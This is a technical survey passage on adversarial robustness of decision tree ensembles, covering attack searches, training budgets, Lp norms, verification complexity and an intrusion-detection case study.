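Gradient attacks find no adversarial examples on trees, so a tree model's robust accuracy may equal its ordinary accuracy just because it was tested with such an attack. Searches that use only the model's score avoid this problem but can miss adversarial examples for other reasons.

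Searches that change one feature at a time and keep a change only if it helps can miss pairs of changes that work only together. Suppose the third leaf in the example tree has the value −3 instead of −1, and the budget is 0.10. Raising $x_1$ alone lowers the score from −2 to −3, so the search undoes it. Raising $x_2$ alone leaves the score at −2, so the search stops, even though changing both features gives a score of +2.

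Other searches try only the two ends of each feature's interval. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, warns that they can miss the effects of a tree's split points inside the interval. Suppose a feature has the value 0.50 and the prediction is different only for values between 0.52 and 0.53. With a budget of 0.05, the search tries 0.45 and 0.55 and misses the weakness.

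In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found such narrow reversals, which they call glitches, in almost every published model they examined. In one model for diagnosing breast cancer, a slight increase in the number of concave points on the cell boundaries made the predicted likelihood of malignancy drop abruptly, and a further slight increase made it jump back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

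Andriushchenko and Hein's attack also tries only the ends. They call this the attack's only obvious disadvantage but think it is unlikely to matter when the box is small, because the attack came close to the exact value for many models. The table shows much wider gaps for ordinary trees, though some of the difference may come from using only 20 random steps.

Testing at several budgets can expose the fault. In the example, a budget of 0.025 puts the upper end of the interval at 0.525, and the attack succeeds. At 0.05 the attack fails, so the measured robust accuracy rises with the budget, which true robust accuracy cannot do. The rise disappears if every input successfully attacked at one budget is counted as successfully attacked at all larger budgets, but this does not find the changes that the attack missed at every budget.

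A better search for trees tries values on both sides of every threshold inside the interval. Zaro's version tries up to 24 values per feature, plus the two ends of the interval, and goes through all the features three times. If an interval contains too many thresholds for that limit, it picks some at random. This finds the best value for a single feature in most cases but can miss pairs of changes that work only together.

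### Training with a different budget

Papers on robust trees mostly train and test with the same budget, although Gerlach and colleagues tuned the training budget separately.

A training budget that is too small can leave a model vulnerable to larger perturbations, because robust training does not distinguish between splits that are all safe at that budget. Suppose two features each separate the classes perfectly, with a gap of 0.12 between the classes on one and 0.40 on the other. At a training budget of 0.05, both splits get a perfect score, and the algorithm may choose the one with the narrower gap. The nearest examples are then only 0.06 from the threshold, so an attack can push them across it when the model is tested at 0.10. At a training budget of 0.10, only the split with the wider gap gets a perfect score.

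Raising the training budget usually reduces accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees of depth 4 and 8 with a range of budgets on three datasets and measured their ordinary test error. The error rose consistently on the diabetes and RNA data, but on sandals and sneakers, robust training slightly reduced it over a range of budgets. The experiment does not include the same models' robust error at several test budgets, so it does not show how much robustness a larger training budget adds.

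The comparison of TREANT with the robust trees of Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed that the effect of a mismatch also depends on the method. Vos and Verwer conclude in their GROOT paper that the threat model used in training needs to be close to the one used in testing. Their evidence comes from models trained under one norm and tested under another, so it doesn't show how far two budgets in the same norm may differ.

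GROOT also has a setting $\rho$, the share of examples in the ambiguity set that the attacker can move. Lowering it weakens the attacker during training without shrinking the box. If a split has eight ambiguous examples and $\rho$ is 0.25, the algorithm treats two as movable and leaves the other six on their original sides. Vos and Verwer give the example of malware, where only some creators will alter their code to avoid detection. A smaller budget would suit cases where every attacker tries but none can change much. Both adjustments give up some robustness for accuracy, but using $\rho$ still requires choosing $\epsilon$.

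### When the budget is too large

At a large enough training budget, the best model ignores its input and always predicts the more common class. For features that run from 0 to 1, this happens at a budget of 0.5 at the latest, because no split then separates the classes under attack and the training algorithm stops at a single leaf. On the blood donor data, it happened at 0.1.

Models can become very simple before they collapse. Andriushchenko and Hein allowed up to 300 stumps per ensemble and kept the number that gave the lowest robust error on validation data. With their exact training method, they kept two stumps for breast cancer at a budget of 0.3 and one for diabetes at 0.05.

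If 65% of patients are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" has a robust accuracy of 65% at every budget, because no attack can change its prediction. At large budgets it will beat most other models. Its average minimum distance is even more misleading, because the distance is infinite for every correct prediction. A horizontal line at the share of the more common class shows the budget at which each model's robust-accuracy curve drops below it and the model stops being useful.

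Some of a model's failures may come from the size of the budget. Chandra and colleagues examined a boosted ensemble that Chen and colleagues had published for the engine signals in ijcnn1. Out of 2,200 test inputs, 258 had an evading input within the budget. For 35 of these, the training data contained examples of both classes within the same distance, so a change of class was to be expected. For 137, the nearby training examples all belonged to one class, which points to a fault in the model. The other 86 had too few nearby training examples to tell.

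### Intrusion detection at budgets from 0.05 to 0.5

Zaro's study of network attacks shows both the uses and the limits of testing at several budgets. The detectors classify network connections, called flows, as benign or malicious. Each flow has 82 numeric features, and the attacker can change 42 of them, such as the number, size and timing of the packets they send. The attacker can't change the server's responses, protocol fields or control flags.

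The budget applies to standardised logarithms, so it limits the factor by which a feature can change. A budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker multiply or divide $1+\lvert x\rvert$ by up to $e^{\epsilon\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. At a budget of 0.2, the median factor for the 42 features is 1.9, so the attacker could change a typical feature from 1,000 to any value between about 530 and 1,900. Zaro considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible for an attacker and includes 0.5 only as a stress test.

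The table shows the share of malicious flows that four models still detected under SimBA, a search that tries only the endpoints of each interval. None of the models was trained for robustness. Each used a cut-off that flagged about 1% of benign flows. Only malicious flows could be perturbed, so these rates are not robust accuracies over both classes.

| Budget | Median factor | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
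|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

At a budget of 0.5, the convolutional network misses four fifths of the flows, while both tree ensembles still detect more than 99%. A test at 0.1 alone would not reveal this difference, because all four models appear equally robust at that budget.

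Because SimBA can step over splits, Zaro also ran the search that tries values around each threshold. At a budget of 0.5, detection was 99.3% for the random forest and 99.2% for XGBoost. Zaro then ran an exact check with the program of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows from each of six attack families, with five repetitions. The check required whole numbers to stay whole and each minimum, mean and maximum to stay in that order.

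| Budget | Random forest, exact check | XGBoost, exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The results are given as ranges because the solver gave no usable answer for 49 flows. For XGBoost at 0.5, the proven minimum of 99.3% is above the 99.2% that remained after the search. This would be impossible if both tests used the same flows and allowed the same changes, so the tests probably differed in some detail. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that these trees withstand nearly all changes in the box.

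This result is surprising for ordinary trees, which fail on almost every handwritten digit at a budget of 0.3. Zaro suggests that many of the splits use features the attacker can't change, but did not test this. If that is the reason, the result depends more on the list of 42 features than on the budget, and anyone who believes attackers can influence the server's responses would need to rerun the test.

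Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows could not exist in a real network because they broke a relation between features, such as the rule that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Recalculating the dependent features after each step made almost no difference for the tree models. With SimBA at a budget of 0.5, the detection rate was 99.7% for the random forest and 99.4% for XGBoost.

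High detection at every budget did not carry over to new kinds of attack. Zaro retrained each model without one of the six attack families, such as port scans or password guessing, and tested it on the missing family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost, 25.8% for the convolutional network and 22.8% for the transformer. XGBoost caught only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing flows when it had not seen them in training.

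Testing at a larger budget doesn't measure how well a classifier detects new attack families. It still covers only variations of attacks in the data, each within a box around a known attack, and a new family may lie far outside all the boxes. The two tree ensembles had the same worst detection rate of 99.7% at budgets up to 0.2, yet the random forest caught almost twice as many flows from unseen families. The random forest again did better on a second dataset, with 83.3% against 71.0%.

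## What changes when the norm is changed

Changing the norm can change which attack is smallest, and even which of two models looks more robust. In the three-stump example, the attacker can make the score positive either by raising $x_2$ by 0.14 or by raising $x_1$ by 0.10 and $x_2$ by 0.05. The minimum distance in each norm is the size of whichever change is smaller in that norm.

| Norm | Raise $x_2$ by 0.14 | Raise $x_1$ by 0.10 and $x_2$ by 0.05 | Minimum distance |
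|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| L2 | 0.14 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Infinity norm | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An attacker limited by L0 or L1 changes only $x_2$, while one limited by L2 or the infinity norm changes both features. With a budget of 0.12, the attack succeeds under L2 and the infinity norm but fails under L1.

Suppose a second model consists of one stump that tests $x_2$ against 0.42. The same input is 0.12 below that threshold, so its minimum distance is 0.12 in L1, L2 and the infinity norm. This model is more robust than the three stumps in the infinity norm and L2, but less robust in L1.

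### Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

For any change to $d$ features, the sizes in three of the norms satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_1\le\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

Minimum distances follow the same order. In the three-stump example, with two features, the chain reads 0.10, 0.112, 0.14, 0.158, 0.20. The inequalities also show how far a proof of robustness in one norm extends to the others:

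| A proof at budget $\epsilon$ in | covers L1 up to | covers L2 up to | covers the infinity norm up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| L2 | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ |
| L1 | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ | $\epsilon/d$ |

With many features, the last column becomes very small. For images of 784 pixels, a proof at an L1 budget of 1.0 guarantees robustness only up to an infinity-norm budget of 0.0013, about a third of one grey level. An infinity-norm proof at 0.3 converts to an L1 budget of 0.3, although the infinity-norm box contains changes that add up to 235.

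These are worst cases, and trees often do better. The factor $d$ can be replaced by the number of features that the smallest infinity-norm attack has to change. In a single tree, that number is at most the depth, because the path to a leaf tests no more features than it has splits. The L1 distance for a tree of depth five is therefore at most five times the infinity-norm distance, even if the data have 784 features. An ensemble has no such small limit, because an attacker may have to change the path through many trees.

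Unlike the other norms, L0 ignores the size of each change. If features run from 0 to 1, an infinity-norm proof at a budget below 1 doesn't rule out an attack that moves one feature across its whole range. Changing $K$ features has an L1 size of at most $K$, so an L1 proof at a budget of 1 covers every possible change to any one feature.

Some recent certificates use distances that have no fixed equivalent as an infinity-norm budget. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), for example, measures distance by the paths that two inputs take through the trees. A tiny change to an input may alter many of these paths, while a larger change that crosses no threshold alters none. The paper's guarantees also apply to a linear model built from the paths rather than to the forest.

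### Why a shared budget is harder to check

Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget, so the worst case for an ensemble of stumps no longer splits into a separate search for each feature. Wang and colleagues proved that this makes exact verification NP-complete for every finite positive $p$, by translating the knapsack problem into a stump ensemble.

A knapsack problem gives each of several items a weight and a value. The question is whether some selection stays within a weight limit and reaches a target value. In the translation, each item becomes a feature with one stump:

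| Knapsack problem | Stump ensemble under L1 |
|---|---|
| Weight of an item | Distance from the feature's value to the threshold |
| Value of an item | Fall in the score when the feature crosses the threshold |
| Weight limit | Budget |
| Target value | Starting score |

For other norms, each distance is the $p$-th root of the corresponding weight, and the budget is the $p$-th root of the weight limit. The attack succeeds exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, so a fast exact method for stumps would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

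To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose the score is 9, the attacker has to make it negative, and the L1 budget is 0.10.

| Feature | Distance to threshold | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 |

Crossing feature 1's threshold lowers the score most per unit of distance, but the score is still 2 and the remaining budget of 0.04 is too small to cross either of the other thresholds. Crossing the thresholds of features 2 and 3 instead uses the whole budget and brings the score to −1. Three features give eight combinations to try, and 100 features give more than $10^{30}$.

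This problem doesn't arise at either extreme of the family of norms. Under the infinity norm, an attacker with a budget of 0.06 crosses all three thresholds at once. Under L0, changing any feature uses the same amount of the budget, so an attacker who may change $K$ features can pick the $K$ that lower the score most by doing little more than sorting the features.

NP-completeness describes how the work can grow as models get larger, so the problem may still be easy for small models. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues took at most 0.11 seconds per input for L1 on ensembles of 20 stumps. Robust training takes more computation because it must solve the problem for every training example each time it adds a stump.

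### A bound by dynamic programming

For that purpose, Wang and colleagues adapt a standard method for knapsack problems. It works through the features one at a time and records the lowest score that the attacker can reach with each amount of budget. Let $D(b,j)$ be that score if the attacker uses at most $b$ on the first $j$ features, and let $C(s,j)$ be the lowest output of the stumps on feature $j$ when it moves by at most $s$. For L1,

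$$D(b,j+1)=\min_{0\le s\le b}\ \big[\,D(b-s,\,j)+C(s,\,j+1)\,\big]$$

The attacker tries every way of dividing the budget between the next feature and all the earlier ones. For L2, the squared changes add up to the squared budget, so the program has to divide the squared budget instead.

Since $b$ and $s$ can take any value, the program restricts them to a grid. It rounds the distance to each threshold down to a grid point, which gives the attacker a slight advantage, so the program can prove robustness but not disprove it.

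In the example with three features, an attacker with a budget of 0.09 can cross only one threshold, and the score stays at 2 or above. The program proves this with a grid of 0.01 but not with a grid of 0.02. With the coarser grid, it rounds the two distances of 0.05 down to 0.04 each and the budget down to 0.08, so it allows both crossings.

On five datasets, the resulting bound on robust test error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value, and the program ran 40 to 120 times faster. Wang and colleagues used grids between 0.0002 and 0.01, with finer grids for datasets with smaller budgets.

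For ensembles of larger trees, they extended the graph method of Chen and colleagues. Since checking boxes in pairs is not enough under L1 or L2, the extended method finds the box where the leaves overlap and measures its distance from the input. Its L1 bounds for ensembles of 20 trees were exact on four of the five datasets and 0.2 points too high on the other.

### A budget that runs down along a tree path

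A shared budget also changes how one trains a tree, because crossing a threshold near the root leaves less for the splits below, as in TREANT. Wang and colleagues therefore give each training example its own remaining budget at each node:

$$\epsilon(x)=\Big(\epsilon^{p}-\sum_{t\in E}\lvert x_{j_t}-\eta_t\rvert^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Here $E$ is the set of splits, among those above the node, where the attacker has pushed the example to the other side. Split $t$ compares feature $j_t$ with the threshold $\eta_t$.

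Suppose the root tests $x_1$ against 0.50, the next split tests $x_2$ against 0.35, and the example is at (0.40, 0.30). With an L1 budget of 0.12, crossing the first threshold leaves 0.02, less than the 0.05 needed to cross the second. With an L2 budget of 0.12, it leaves $\sqrt{0.12^2-0.10^2}=0.066$, which is enough. The example is therefore in the ambiguity set of the second split under L2 but not under L1.

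The algorithm uses each feature at most once on a path, because the formula would otherwise count part of the same movement twice. For ensembles, it finds the worst case for each earlier tree separately and adds these up, as Andriushchenko and Hein do for the infinity norm, and the result is just as pessimistic.

Wang and colleagues also found that training works better if the budget starts small and grows as the algorithm adds stumps or levels. If training starts with the full budget, the first few stumps allow too much perturbation, which makes it harder for later stumps to use the limit that the features share.

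### Models that are easy to check in every norm

For a single tree, changing the norm barely affects verification time. With $n$ nodes and $d$ features, measuring the distance from the input to every leaf's box takes $O(nd)$ time in any norm. Calzavara and colleagues reduce this to $O(n)$ by updating the distance at each node instead of recomputing it, since moving from a node to its child changes the gap on only one feature.

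The restricted forests called large-spread ensembles are also easy to check in every norm. Their thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice the budget apart, so the smallest attacks on different trees change different features.

To check a prediction, the program finds the smallest change to the input that would make each tree, taken separately, vote for the wrong class. An attacker has to flip a majority of the trees, so the program keeps only as many of these changes as a majority requires, starting with the smallest. It then combines their sizes by taking the largest for the infinity norm, the sum for L0 or L1, and the square root of the sum of squares for L2.

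Suppose five trees each use a different feature, and the smallest changes that flip their votes are 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.014. Flipping three votes, enough to change the majority, takes a change of 0.009 in the infinity norm, 0.012 in L2 or 0.019 in L1. With a budget of 0.010, the attack succeeds only under the infinity norm.

When every tree has one vote, the knapsack problem doesn't arise because the attacker can simply change the votes that require the smallest perturbations. Trees in a boosted ensemble differ in how much they can move the score, so the attacker may have to weigh a tree's influence against the perturbation it requires. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard under L0 and under every Lp norm with positive integer $p$, including L1 and L2. Verification stays easy under the infinity norm because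 the attacker can reach the worst available leaf of every tree at the same time.

The table compares the cost of exact verification. $T$ is the number of trees or stumps, and $N$ is the total number of nodes.

| Model | Infinity norm | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ | $O(n)$ |
| Stump ensemble | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(T+d\log d)$ | NP-complete |
| Large-spread forest with majority vote | $O(N+T\log T)$ | $O(N+T\log T)$ | $O(N+T\log T)$ |
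| Large-spread boosted ensemble | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Unrestricted tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The L0 case is easy for stumps but hard for large-spread boosted trees, because reaching a leaf of a deeper tree can require changing several features. The trees then differ in how much of the L0 budget they use, so the knapsack problem returns.

The restriction on thresholds made verification much faster for forests of 101 trees that distinguish twos from sixes. Calzavara and colleagues checked a large-spread forest on the whole test set in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. For an ordinary forest of the same size, a leading verifier ran for about four hours, used 64 GB, and left 190 images undecided.

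Such a forest is harder to build. In the ordinary forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the rule, so discarding trees was not enough, and their algorithm also moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. At the largest budgets, the accuracy of 101-tree forests fell from 98% to 88% on malware and from 94% to 85% on web spam, but stayed at 99% on the digits.

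The finished forests were tested under three norms with the same budget in each. For twos and sixes at 0.015, a forest of 25 trees had a robust accuracy of 83% under the infinity norm, 88% under L2 and 93% under L1. With 101 trees, the figures were 94%, 95% and 97%.

On malware, the larger forest's accuracy was 88% both without an attack and under attack in all three norms, so hardly any attack succeeded. Calzavara and colleagues explain that the forest relies on categorical features and features with widely spaced values, whose thresholds an attacker can't cross in any norm. The result doesn't show whether the norm would matter at a budget large enough to lower accuracy.

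### Four norms on the same images

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models and found that the two tree ensembles, boosted trees and a random forest, were the most brittle in all four norms. The other five models were two linear classifiers, a neural network, a support vector machine and a classifier built from the maxima of several linear functions.

The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to evade. Its distances and the neural network's came from attacks, so both models may look more robust than they are. The distances for the other models were exact. The tree ensembles ranked as less robust than every other model, including those with exact distances.

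How easily a model is evaded also depends on how it distributes its weights. Of the two linear classifiers, the one whose training concentrates large weights on a few pixels was noticeably easier to evade than the one that spreads its weights out.

The same paper shows that increasing robustness in one norm can reduce robustness in the others. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees against L0 attacks by adding altered images to the training data. Before fitting each new tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, choosing the changes that worsened the current model's predictions most.

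A method called symbolic prediction does this quickly. It follows every branch of each tree that an image could reach if one pixel changed, and records which pixel and range of values lead to each leaf. Adding up the results over all trees identifies the most harmful change to a single pixel. Repeating the procedure changes further pixels. After 1,000 rounds, the model had been exposed to more than 11 million altered images.

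Its test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, and it became more robust in L0 than any other model in the comparison. But in L1, L2 and the infinity norm, it was much easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

The solver never finished on the hardened model, so the true gain in L0 may be smaller than reported, and the true losses in the other three norms are at least as large as reported.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method gave no protection in the other norms because each round exposes only the newest tree to the latest attacks, so the fragile trees from the first rounds remain in the ensemble. This accounts better for a lack of improvement than for a loss.

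Another possible reason is that training against an L0 attacker favors models that spread their decisions over many pixels, even if their thresholds are close to the data. For example, one hypothetical model could take a majority vote of 101 stumps on separate pixels, each with a threshold 0.005 from the pixel's value, while another has a single stump whose threshold is 0.40 away.

| Norm | Minimum distance, 101 stumps | Minimum distance, one stump |
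|---|---|---|
| L0 | 51 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.255 | 0.40 |
| L2 | 0.036 | 0.40 |
| Infinity norm | 0.005 | 0.40 |

The 101 stumps do far better in L0 and worse in the other three norms, as the hardened trees do. Nobody has checked whether the hardened trees have the same structure as the stumps.

### Infinity-norm training measured in L1 and L2

Training against the infinity norm had more consistent effects. Chen and colleagues also used the exact program to measure their boosted trees in L1 and L2. The table shows the average minimum distance for ordinary and robust models, with the factor of improvement in brackets.

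| Dataset | Infinity norm | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.201 → 0.406 (2.0) | 0.251 → 0.431 (1.7) | 0.328 → 0.488 (1.5) |
| diabetes | 0.047 → 0.114 (2.4) | 0.059 → 0.135 (2.3) | 0.081 → 0.150 (1.9) |
| cod-rna | 0.034 → 0.054 (1.6) | 0.047 → 0.062 (1.3) | 0.059 → 0.065 (1.1) |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 → 0.037 (1.2) | 0.042 → 0.048 (1.1) | 0.051 → 0.057 (1.1) |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.064 → 0.315 (4.9) | 0.182 → 0.781 (4.3) | 0.721 → 1.843 (2.6) |

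Robust training increased the distance in every norm on every dataset, but least in L1. Training this way keeps thresholds away from the data, so crossing one requires a larger change, but it doesn't force the attacker to change more features. On the digits, the average L1 distance was 11 times the infinity-norm distance for the ordinary model and 6 times for the robust one. This suggests attacks on the robust model concentrate on fewer pixels.

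In single trees, the distances are even closer together:

| Dataset | Tree | Infinity norm | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | ordinary | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.127 |
| ionosphere | robust | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| diabetes | ordinary | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| diabetes | robust | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| breast-cancer | ordinary | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.270 |
| breast-cancer | robust | 0.463 | 0.504 | 0.534 |

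For the robust ionosphere tree, all three averages are 0.358. An input's L1 distance is never below its infinity-norm distance, so equal averages mean the two distances are equal for every input, apart from rounding. This is possible only if the smallest attack changes a single feature, because changing a second would add to the L1 distance.

A small tree makes such attacks likely. Crossing one threshold sends the input into a different branch, where it often reaches a leaf of the other class without further changes. In an ensemble, the attacker has to change the total score, which usually means crossing thresholds on several features.

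The robust ionosphere tree therefore has an L0 distance of 1 for every input tested, so an attacker can change its prediction on any of them by rewriting one of the 34 features. Yet its average infinity-norm distance is more than a third of the full range.

### Training for one norm and testing in another

Wang and colleagues trained stump ensembles in three ways and tested them under both the L1 norm and the infinity norm. The L1 budgets in the table are large enough that neither norm's set of permitted changes contains the other's. All values are robust test errors.

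| Data | Infinity-norm budget | L1 budget | L1 error: ordinary training | L1 error: infinity-norm training | L1 error: L1 training | Infinity-norm error: infinity-norm training | Infinity-norm error: L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 95.6% | 99.3% | 35.8% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 57.1% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 27.6% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 66.0% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
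| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 99.5% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

Infinity-norm training reduced the L1 error by between a third and three quarters on the images, but slightly increased it on breast-cancer, probably because the L1 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker set any one feature to any value. In a separate L0 test of infinity-norm-trained stumps, changing a single feature raised the error to 95.6% on breast-cancer and 100% on diabetes, compared with 26.4% on twos and sixes and 4.5% on ones and fives. A model that uses nine or ten tumour measurements depends more on each of them than an image classifier depends on one pixel.

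In the other direction, L1 training carried over well to the infinity norm. For twos and sixes, the conversion formula guarantees robustness only up to an infinity-norm budget of 0.0013, yet the L1-trained stumps had a robust test error of 15.3% at 0.3. The formula has to hold even for models that can be defeated by small changes to all 784 pixels, and these stumps evidently don't have that weakness.

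However, the L1-trained stumps may not be useful under an L1 attack. About 35% of the tumours in the breast-cancer data are malignant, so a model that always predicts "benign" has about the same error as the stumps (35.8%). For ensembles of five trees, the L1-trained models had a verified L1 error of 47.1% on breast-cancer and 65.2% on sandals and sneakers. Both are worse than always predicting one class, though ordinary and infinity-norm training produced even higher errors.

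Infinity-norm training helped less against L2 changes. With an L2 budget of 0.8, stumps trained for the infinity norm had an error of 66.5% on ones and fives and 85.5% on twos and sixes. L2 training reduced these to 36.6% and 77.0%. Three of the four L2 errors given for ordinary stumps may be copying mistakes, because they are identical to infinity-norm errors of smaller ensembles elsewhere in the paper. This makes it hard to say how much infinity-norm training improved on ordinary training.

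Infinity-norm training and L1 training give similar results when their budgets are equal. On ones and fives at a budget of 0.3, the L1 error was 3.3% after infinity-norm training and 2.8% after L1 training, against 58.8% after ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the infinity-norm box containing every L1 change of the same size.

Small differences in these tables may be unreliable. For twos and sixes at a budget of 0.3, the infinity-norm-trained stumps have an error of 9.6% under L1 and 8.6% under the infinity norm. These figures can't both be right for one model on one test set, because an infinity-norm attacker can also use every L1 attack of that size.

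### When infinity-norm robustness carries over

An infinity-norm proof also covers an attacker whose L1 or L2 budget is no larger than the proven one, but training against infinity-norm perturbations can still reduce accuracy. In all four comparisons at equal budgets, stumps trained this way had higher error rates on unaltered inputs than L1-trained stumps, for example 4.5% against 3.7% on twos and sixes.

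Whether a model withstands larger L1 or L2 budgets depends on how many features an attacker has to change. If the model spreads its decision over many features and keeps its thresholds away from the data, the L1 distance can be several times the infinity-norm distance, as it is for the robust digit classifier. If changing one feature is enough to change the prediction, the distances are equal and the infinity-norm result provides no extra margin. Infinity-norm robust accuracy curves don't distinguish these cases, so an auditor has to measure robustness under the other norm directly.

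Infinity-norm robustness is least informative about an attacker who can replace a few values completely, such as an applicant who can forge one field of a form. The simplest version of this attack, which changes only one feature, is easy to test on any tree ensemble by trying one value in each interval between neighbouring thresholds, one feature at a time. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth four has at most 15,000 thresholds, so the test needs at most about 15,000 predictions per input. Symbolic prediction performs the same test faster.
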